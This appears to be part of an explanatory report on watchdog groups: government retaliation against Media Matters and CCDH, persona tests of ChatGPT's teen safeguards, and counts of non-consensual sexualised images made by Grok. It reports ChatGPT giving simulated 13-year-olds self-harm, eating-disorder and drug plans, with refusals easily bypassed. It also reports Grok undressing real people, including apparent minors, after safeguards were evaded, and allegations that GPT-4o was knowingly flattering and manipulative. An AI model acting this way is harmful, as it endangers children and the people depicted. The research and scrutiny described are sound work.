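The appeals court heard argument on 13 April 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew its demand, saying a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters said the FTC withdrew to avoid losing. According to Media Matters (2026), Thomas Berry of the libertarian Cato Institute, who had followed the argument, also thought the FTC was afraid of a bad precedent. The two sides settled in May. The FTC confirmed that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation and agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

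On the same day, the FTC also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, and the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that does similar work, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The withdrawals fit both the FTC's explanation that the settlement had made all three demands unnecessary and the other explanation, since all three organisations were suing the agency.

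NewsGuard tried cooperating before it went to court. It gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten meetings with the agency's staff, who kept asking for more. Even after the withdrawal, NewsGuard still faces the settlement, which bars the agencies from steering advertisers' money according to outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard sells ratings of roughly that kind, so the FTC could restrict the market for its work without obtaining any more of its files. NewsGuard's lawsuit also concerns a merger settlement in the advertising industry. In October 2026 a D.C. Circuit panel questioned its lawyer about what harm that settlement and the investigation had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

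### Did the groups organise an illegal boycott?

Ferguson acknowledged that an advertiser may leave a platform for any reason, but he was concerned that competing companies might agree to leave together, which antitrust law can forbid. Under this theory, a watchdog that helped arrange such an agreement might share the blame. The theory is reasonable, and some advertisers did belong to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which set standards for where their advertisements should appear.

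X itself tested the theory by suing the alliance's parent body, the World Federation of Advertisers, along with companies such as Mars, Lego and Nestlé. The alliance closed soon afterward, in August 2024, and its parent said this was because the case had drained its money. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026 and barred X from filing it again. She noted that the alliance neither bought advertising space from X for resale nor told X to stop selling directly to its customers. Boyle decided that X's allegations did not amount to an antitrust violation. She did not find that advertisers had decided independently, although The Next Web took the ruling as confirmation that they had. X gave up the dispute with the federation in July 2026, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*.

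Media Matters was not a defendant in that case, though it openly wanted advertisers to leave X. In the FTC case, it argued that publishing what it found on X and urging companies to withdraw are protected speech, relying on Supreme Court decisions that protect politically motivated boycotts. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that Media Matters also argued there was no public evidence of coordination among the advertisers. The FTC never produced any such evidence in these proceedings, although it could reply that it needed the documents to find out.

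Conservatives also press advertisers, as the Parents Television Council did for years over sex and swearing. Ferguson's memo and interview did not discuss conservative boycotts. Walker's explanation was that no conservatives had served in the Biden White House, but that accounts for the focus on former officials better than for an investigation of private groups. Such reprisal is a form of partisan capture. The FTC hears complaints from watchdogs about companies, including AI developers, and here it used its powers against a critic of the president's ally. It also deterred criticism of itself. Media Matters told the court that it had held back a story about conditions the FTC placed on an advertising merger, and that any article mentioning the agency now went through extra editing.

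### The visa bans

On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Ahmed and four Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. It accused them of working to censor Americans or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Ahmed faced detention and deportation because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident. He says his wife and child, who live with him, are US citizens. Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025) reported that he sued and that, two days after the ban, a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

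The officials are right that CCDH wants platforms to remove material that American law allows. Its 2021 report on the "Disinformation Dozen" named twelve people it blamed for most anti-vaccine content on social media and called for platforms to ban them. President Biden's press secretary repeated the report's figures, which Facebook disputed, while the White House was pressing the company to act. A federal appeals court later found that the White House had probably coerced platforms, though the Supreme Court threw out the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Coercion is a serious complaint against the White House, but a private group has no power to compel a platform, and asking one to take down a lawful post is itself lawful speech. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Ahmed argued in his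 suit that the government was using immigration law to punish him for such speech.

In July 2026 a federal judge blocked the wider policy of denying visas to, or deporting, foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech on social media. Ahmed still lost his own case in September. Judge Loretta Preska wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept the order against his detention in force for five more business days so he could appeal. CCDH had asked her for longer, according to its response to the ruling (Sarah K, 2026, *We will not be silenced*).

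Preska doubted the government's reasons, remarking that the Secretary of State had invoked freedom of expression "without a hint of irony" to justify deporting a man for his advocacy. But she could not rule on those reasons, so her doubts did not protect Ahmed.

### How far the protection goes

Courts blocked all three investigative demands against Media Matters, and other watchdogs can cite their reasoning. But each order was preliminary. The D.C. Circuit's decision in the Texas case binds the federal trial court in Washington but is only persuasive elsewhere. Because the FTC withdrew, there was no full ruling on whether its demand was unlawful retaliation, and its promise not to try again covers only Media Matters. A smaller group would need to find lawyers to make the same arguments.

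The First Amendment's ban on retaliation applies to the government, so none of this restrains a private company in the same way. In April 2026, a week after the FTC gave up its demand, the Texas court ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X's lawsuit thus got it some of the information that the FTC had failed to obtain. Rules that penalise abusive lawsuits early would help with this, and some versions of a safe harbour for good-faith testers might too, but neither would have kept Ahmed's case in court.

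## Tests of ChatGPT's protections for children

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13 if a parent agrees. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of how the chatbot answered 13-year-olds in distress. Over the next year OpenAI introduced parental controls, age prediction and a version for teenagers. CCDH and another group, Common Sense Media, tested those protections, and state attorneys general drew on the two groups' work when they sued OpenAI.

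### "Fake Friend"

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a persona test, in which researchers pose as a particular kind of user and record what the system does. CCDH opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. It wrote 20 questions for each, based on what is known about teenagers with these problems, and recorded conversations of up to two hours with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

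All three conversations produced advice that could have endangered a real child, two of them within two minutes. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges for their Associated Press article, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. They found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, and often useful information such as a crisis hotline, but then supplied detailed, personalised plans. It refused some requests, but the researchers easily got round the refusals.

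The best-known figure, 53%, comes from a separate test in which CCDH sent each of the 60 questions to ChatGPT's API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. Its researchers read every response and marked it as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it carried a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. CCDH did not report how often its researchers disagreed, so readers can't tell how many of the 638 were borderline.

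The 53% also depends heavily on which questions CCDH chose. In the API test, 24 of the 60 questions never got a harmful answer in 20 attempts, while the other 36 got one almost 90% of the time. ChatGPT was fairly consistent on each question, so a different list could have produced a much higher or lower percentage. Some questions were mild, such as whether steroids make people bigger and taller, which a health teacher might well answer. Others were open requests for help with self-injury. The more important finding is that so many questions a troubled teenager might plausibly ask got a harmful answer most of the time.

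The app did worse than the API, giving a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 questions compared with the API's 36, even though the researchers asked the API each question 20 times. CCDH suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make ChatGPT more compliant. The conversations probably contributed too, because researchers using the app could build on earlier answers and persist after a refusal. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways, treated the difference between app and API results as the safety that the consumer product adds.

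An API request carries no birth date, so the 53% does not measure how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 13-year-olds. The missing birth date may have made little difference in August 2025, since ChatGPT seemed to ignore a persona's age in the app as well, according to O'Brien and Ortutay. It matters more for later tests because OpenAI now applies extra protections to accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and a test through the API would miss those protections.

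OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It told the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) next tested how OpenAI handled user complaints. OpenAI directs users in the European Union to an online form for reporting content, to comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. In September 2025, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and held two conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT, which was by then running GPT-5. The next day they reported the 20 worst responses, then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without indicating which report it was answering, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

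Counting replies takes much less judgement than deciding which answers are harmful, so this result is harder to dispute than the 53%. It is also narrower, because all 20 reports came from one account on one day and OpenAI may have handled them as a group. A missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report, but a child who files one sees only the reply. The test also showed that GPT-5, which OpenAI launched the day after "Fake Friend" came out, could still give a 13-year-old harmful answers.

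### What OpenAI changed, and who can take credit

OpenAI made three main changes for teenagers:

| Change | Date | Pressure in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, with alerts to parents who link their accounts | September 2025 | "Fake Friend", a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, questions from regulators |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Seven more lawsuits |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | A lawsuit by the state of Florida |

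The parental controls let parents restrict the hours when a teenager can use ChatGPT, and alert parents in a few high-risk situations. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the topics and times of their conversations. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings and filters that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. It includes a filter for sensitive content that teenagers can't switch off. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it extended the parental alerts to eating disorders. Under OpenAI's rules, the model also should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings.

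The timing of OpenAI's promise of parental controls suggests that the families' lawyers influenced the company more than CCDH did. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the company promised the controls the same day. It had probably started planning them earlier, but it seems to have announced them that day because of the lawsuit.

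Within weeks, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, wrote to the company about deaths linked to its chatbot, and the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. OpenAI set out its plans for age prediction on 16 September, the day Adam's father testified to a Senate committee.

Other companies' behaviour also suggests that CCDH's report was not the main cause of OpenAI's changes. "Fake Friend" tested only ChatGPT, but OpenAI's competitors acted too. That October, Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, said it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. Both companies had received the FTC's order, and families had already sued Character.AI.

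OpenAI's later changes partly matched the demands of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) asked OpenAI for meaningful age restrictions, and age prediction goes some way towards that. The later alerts about eating disorders cover one of the three subjects CCDH had tested. But parents and officials were asking for similar things, and nothing public shows that OpenAI took either idea from CCDH.

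The lawsuits can also uncover evidence that a persona test cannot. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the seven cases filed that November accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative. A court can order OpenAI to hand over any such warnings. One of the cases, which concerns Amaurie Lacey, who died by suicide at 17, is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. CCDH showed that someone with a new account could get dangerous answers in an afternoon, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss the families' cases as isolated events.

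### Before and after ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT before and after the August 2026 launch. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. After 18 August, it checked that its accounts had the new version and ran the same prompts again. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Comparing the two rounds gives better evidence about the new features than a single test would, although any other update OpenAI made to ChatGPT in those weeks could also have affected the second round.

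The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It called on OpenAI to pause marketing of the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. In August 2025, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk". The worse rating doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT had become more dangerous, because the new assessment judged features that did not exist a year earlier, including whether they worked as OpenAI had promised.

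Some protections worked. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or engage in sexual or romantic role-play. "Fake Friend" was so alarming because ChatGPT had given such instructions, so the later finding suggests real progress, though the two groups used different prompts.

ChatGPT was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. After the launch, testers using accounts registered to 13-year-olds sent 201 prompts that warranted a crisis or medical resource (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*). ChatGPT offered such a resource 74% of the time and named a crisis hotline 23%. It encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult 94% of the time, but the Institute did not count that as a referral.

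If it had, the failure rate would have fallen from about a quarter to 6% at most. The stricter rule is reasonable, because a teenager in danger may have no adult to trust, or may be in danger from one. But a parent who reads that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals could easily assume it said nothing helpful in those cases.

OpenAI answered that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotlines displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both sides could be right, because displays can rise while ChatGPT still fails to show a hotline in a quarter of the cases that need one. Displays would also rise if more teenagers talked about a crisis. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of conversations about a crisis in which a hotline appeared.

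The Institute also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime. The Institute says it tested repeatedly "over many days", which may be less than two weeks. Even so, there is a good case for applying the full protections as soon as a user claims to be 13, because a child could be in danger well before the two weeks are up and an adult who was joking would lose little.

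The Institute and OpenAI also disagreed about the purpose of Study Hours. Parents can set these hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to give hints instead of answers. The Institute considered it a failure that teenagers could leave this mode. OpenAI said it had made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting education experts and teenagers. The two sides agree on how Study Hours work, so the useful question is whether OpenAI makes it clear to parents that they are setting a default that teenagers can override.

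### The missing parental alerts

The most serious finding was that no parent received an alert when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with ChatGPT for up to an hour. The testers had created more than a dozen new accounts and linked them to a parent's account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a separate test in which 450 prompts produced two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. The sensitive conversations continued after each alert, but no further alerts came.

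The Institute received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. It inferred that the system responds more to an account's history than to how serious a message is.

OpenAI offered another explanation. Before linking accounts, it checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult, which can take several hours. OpenAI said that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, and that it has committed to alerting parents within an hour once accounts are linked. This would explain why only older accounts produced alerts, since they had had time to finish linking, and so it weakens the Institute's theory about account history.

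Common Sense Media stood by its findings, replying that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. This only partly answers the objection, because "several hours" can mean more than three. The 450-prompt test is better evidence against OpenAI, because an account with weeks of history had almost certainly finished linking, yet later conversations triggered no new alerts.

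Two alerts in 450 prompts does not amount to a failure rate of more than 99%, because OpenAI had promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a message can warrant a hotline number without warranting an alert to the child's parents. To measure how often the alerts fail, the psychiatrists would also have had to mark which messages should reach a parent, and testers would have had to wait a day after linking each account.

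Common Sense Media says it learned of the delay OpenAI cites only after its tests. If professional testers did not know that the alerts could take hours to start working, most parents probably didn't either. A parent who links the accounts because a child is already in trouble may need the alerts that evening.

### "Safety Not Found"

CCDH published another report on ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes the main results. CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple methods to get around the safeguards. Parents almost never received a notification when a child appeared to be in crisis.

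The fall from 53% to 41% does not establish progress since "Fake Friend", because the 53% figure came from questions sent through the API and would have changed with a different list of questions. Only a repeat of the original test, with the same questions sent the same way, could show whether there has been any.

The 41% also looks hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's finding, a month earlier, that ChatGPT generally did not give dangerous instructions. The groups may have asked different questions or defined harm differently. CCDH's earlier definition covered any answer that could lead to unsafe behaviour, which includes much more than instructions. The 82% is relevant to teenagers who are determined to get an answer, but much less so to those who give up after a refusal.

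The two groups agree much more closely about alerts. Both found that parents seldom received them, so a scoring mistake by one group is unlikely to explain the result. Both could still have tested accounts too soon after linking them.

### How the findings reached attorneys general

Most American states have laws against deceptive business practices that let an attorney general sue a company for describing its product falsely. A persona test suits such a case well because the company has told parents that the product is safe for teenagers, and the test shows how the product responded when someone said they were a teenager.

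Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. It cites CCDH's work directly and through the Associated Press story. It also cites Common Sense Media's survey figures on teenagers' use of AI for companionship, and the group's advice that nobody under 18 should use it that way. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, used CCDH's evidence while the Republican administration was trying to deport CCDH's chief executive.

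The complaint overstates what the research had found. It claims that "every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result", but cites only "Fake Friend". An Associated Press story cited earlier in the complaint reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "moderate risk", with enough protections to make it safer than chatbots built to act as characters or romantic partners. The evidence was also ten months old. CCDH had tested GPT-4o before OpenAI introduced parental controls or age prediction. The complaint acknowledges the parental controls, but points out that they do nothing unless a family chooses to link its accounts.

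Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, a week after Common Sense Media published its assessment. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of endangering children and misleading consumers. The assessment probably did not prompt these suits, because eight attorneys general would have needed more than a week to prepare coordinated cases. Seven of the eight were Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

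The link to Oregon's lawsuit is much clearer. Dan Rayfield, the state's Democratic attorney general, sued on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion. The complaint cites Common Sense Media's tests, Megaw reports, including the adult accounts that never switched and the missing alerts. Rayfield told a reporter that no particular incident in Oregon had led to the case, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Systematic tests presumably matter more in a case without a local victim at its centre. Common Sense Media's tests also gave Oregon current evidence about ChatGPT for Teens, which Florida could not have had in June.

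CCDH says that "Fake Friend" is also helping Oregon's case. This is plausible, because the state's press release, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), refers to "multiple studies" in which ChatGPT wrote suicide notes, one of CCDH's most widely reported findings. *Safety Not Found* came out too late to have influenced the complaint.

Because Oregon relies on the assessment, OpenAI can repeat the objections it has already made to it. According to OPB, the state alleges that the teenage version did not alert parents when a child raised subjects such as suicide, but Common Sense Media found that alerts came rarely, and only on older accounts. OpenAI's lawyers will probably raise the linking delay, and the state will then need the testers' records of when each account was linked. But the court could order OpenAI to disclose how many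 alerts it has sent, which neither watchdog could find out on its own.

### Common Sense Media's ties to OpenAI and the industry

Common Sense Media has both worked with OpenAI and criticised it. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to produce guidance on AI for families and teachers. In January 2026, after proposing separate California ballot measures on children and AI, they agreed to back a joint one. Nine months later Common Sense Media was urging OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

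The Youth AI Safety Institute also takes money from the industry. It says its funders include philanthropies and companies, including makers of some products it evaluates. It also says it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes.

The ChatGPT rating is evidence that this independence is real, at least in this case. A group that wanted to please OpenAI would not have used the words "unacceptable risk", and its head would not have told Fried, a reporter, that the launch felt like marketing without the engineering to back it up. But one harsh rating can't show how the Institute treats companies in general, and harshness towards OpenAI would not be reassuring if one of its competitors were paying the Institute.

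The disclosure with the rating lists no companies or amounts, so parents can't tell whether OpenAI or one of its rivals helped to pay for the Institute's work. Listing the funders beside each rating would be an easy improvement, but running the same prompts on every major chatbot would be a better one, because favouritism would then show up in the scores or in the choice of products. The Institute already takes some steps that make its results harder to skew. It set a pass mark of 95% for the most serious harms, and before anyone saw ChatGPT's answers, psychiatrists decided which of the 450 prompts in the alert test needed a crisis resource.

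Groups that rely on donations face a different temptation, because alarming results probably bring in more money. "Fake Friend" asks readers to donate before it presents any findings. Company money can also reach the journalists who check a watchdog's work. The Associated Press disclosed at the end of its story about the report that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

Some contact with OpenAI would have improved the October assessment. If the Institute had asked in advance how long it takes to link two accounts, it could have waited before testing the alerts, and OpenAI's best objection would not have applied. A watchdog can ask that kind of question without taking the company's money or letting it see the results first.

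## Counting sexualised images made by Grok

Watchdogs tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers because they could not see what it told real ones. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on X, where anyone can tag the @Grok account beneath a post and its reply appears in the same thread. When users began in late December 2025 to ask Grok to undress people in photographs, outsiders could collect and count the results.

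### How the images spread

xAI gave @Grok the ability to edit images in about April 2025 and added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X on 23 and 24 December, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The company told the commissioner that it learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. Three days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

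Requests then surged. @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Users, journalists and advocacy groups had warned about Grok before anyone published a count of the sexualised images it made. In August 2025, fifteen groups asked officials to investigate Grok's image tool, and they repeated the request on 5 January in the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). By 3 January, Grok had responded to users' complaints with a post about "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.

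### From 20,000 images to three million

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), published on 22 January. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. CCDH then scaled up the sample:

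total = images published × share of the sample classed as sexualised

4.62 million × (12,995 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 3.0 million

(CCDH rounds the number of images to 4.6 million, but its published totals imply about 4.62 million.)

A different random sample of 20,000 images would have given a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). With *p* at 65%, the margin is about 0.66 percentage points, or 31,000 images either way, which is 1% of three million.

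The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to an estimate of 23,338. The margin of error is smaller in absolute terms, at about 4,500 images, but it is 19% of the estimate, so the total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000. For a rare category, the relative margin depends almost entirely on how many examples the sample contains, and 101 is not many. Halving the margin would take a sample four times as large.

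Classification mistakes also matter more for the rare category. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. If reviewers misjudged the ages of ten people, the estimate for children would change by about 2,300, or 10%, while ten mistakes among the 12,995 would barely change the larger estimate. CCDH had people check the suspected images of children and counted only those who were clearly under 18, so it probably missed some older teenagers.

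Classification is a bigger source of doubt about the three million figure than sampling. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its AI tool. F1 combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. The true total would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a miss. The two kinds of mistake probably partly offset each other, but the possible error is still far larger than the 1% from sampling.

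### Why the counts differ

Three other counts covered parts of the same period. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, and classified them with Google's Gemini model (*Grok Unleashed*, 2026). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, examined a single day of Grok's output, and Bloomberg published the results on 7 January in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

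| Who counted | Images posted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Oh | 5–6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, scaled up to 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, scaled up to 3.0 million |

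The gap between 1.8 million and 3.0 million is too large for sampling error to explain. *The New York Times* counted only women and deliberately estimated low, while CCDH counted everyone and included any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH's figure will seem too high to readers who don't consider a bikini picture sexualised. A bikini that a stranger added to a woman's photograph is different from one she chose to wear, but CCDH could not tell these apart because it did not examine the requests or the original photographs.

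The three million therefore includes images of invented people and any that people asked Grok to make of themselves, so it is not a count of non-consensual images. CCDH stated this limit plainly, but others left it out. Canada's privacy commissioner described the figure as three million "sexualized deepfakes", and a later academic study described it as an estimate of images of real people. Many of the images probably were non-consensual, since Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, nearly always to someone else's post. But the 95% covers every kind of request, so it does not show what share of the sexualised images were non-consensual.

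The figures for children are also easy to misread. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, which is 0.15% of the sample and less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%. Bouchaud and CCDH covered different days and used different definitions, so neither figure disproves the other, but the gap is another reason to treat 23,000 as a rough estimate.

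*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images". Neither count can test that denial, because most of the 30 images Bouchaud found showed bikinis or transparent clothes, and CCDH's definition doesn't require nudity.

### What the counts added

On 8 January X limited @Grok's image-making to paying users. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. CCDH and *The New York Times* didn't publish their totals until 22 January, so they cannot have caused either change. Oh's figures came out the day before the first restriction. They may have added to the pressure, but officials in several countries were already looking into Grok. TechSpot listed France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil.

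The counts undermined the company's explanation. X and xAI told Canada's commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "floss". Some did, but more than half of the images showed people in little clothing, which looks like ordinary use of the feature. AI Forensics (2026) also found that simple, direct requests worked. In Oh's comparison, the other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, against Grok's 6,700, so xAI could hardly argue that its users would have made as many elsewhere.

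Individual reports could not have established any of this, but they showed that the abuse was real and what it did to particular women, which was enough for the first official responses. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, California's attorney general began one on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. By then AI Forensics had also sent images of suspected minors to French regulators, who could act on a specific image without knowing the total.

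Thirty-five American attorneys general, led by those of Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania, wrote to xAI later in January, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They accepted that the restrictions "appear to have reduced the volume" of images but wanted assurances that the improvement would last.

### How officials used the figures

At least three official documents or statements cite CCDH's count. Baltimore quoted it in the fifth paragraph of its March complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner cited CCDH and AI Forensics in June but took no position on the exact volume. The commissioner needed to establish only that the images existed, which X and xAI did not deny. The commissioner found that the companies lacked valid consent to use people's personal information in this way.

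Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, cited the count when he sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX and X, on 23 November 2026. Willis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*, reports that Jones also used CCDH's finding that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children were still visible in X posts a week or more later. That is about 29 of the 101 images in the sample. It is still strong evidence against a company that promises zero tolerance, because even a few such images contradict the promise.

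Oregon filed a similar suit the same day, in coordination with Virginia. Both states rely on consumer protection law, as Baltimore does, and argue that the companies avoided ordinary safeguards while promoting a "spicy mode". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, had sued OpenAI six days earlier.

The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish "intimate" AI images of people without their consent. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that "intimate" typically means nude, so many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's total may fall outside the law. A consumer protection case avoids this problem because it can focus on whether the companies misled people about their safeguards.

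CCDH's total will be less useful for setting penalties. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, but CCDH counted images worldwide and cannot say how many involved Virginians. Multiplying $2,500 by three million would also assume that every image was a separate violation. The court would need the companies' records to estimate the number of violations much more precisely.

### Whether the restrictions worked

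The restrictions, or something X did around the same time, sharply reduced the public images. The AI Forensics report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The comparison is useful because the group measured roughly the same thing both times. The timing is odd because X did not announce its ban on revealing pictures of real people until the 14th. The earlier payment rule would reduce the number of images, but it is less clear why it would reduce the share so much. Paying users may have wanted different pictures, or xAI may have added filters before announcing them.

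Some abuse continued in public. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had refused them official access to its data. They analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer checked all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 requests from users who said they were the person pictured.

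The human check removed 42% of the cases that the model had flagged. The model wrongly flagged only about 2% of the harmless conversations, but there were so many harmless conversations that these mistakes nearly doubled the count for a category that made up 3% of the total. Any automated count of a rare abuse has this problem, so CCDH was right to have people check the images of children.

The 65% and 3% figures do not measure a change in abuse, because CCDH counted any picture that met its definition, whatever the request, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. A better sign of improvement is that Grok made an image in only 2.5% of the conversations Fontana and colleagues collected. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok had asked for one. These two figures compare finished images with requests, but a tenfold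 gap suggests that making images in public had become much less common.

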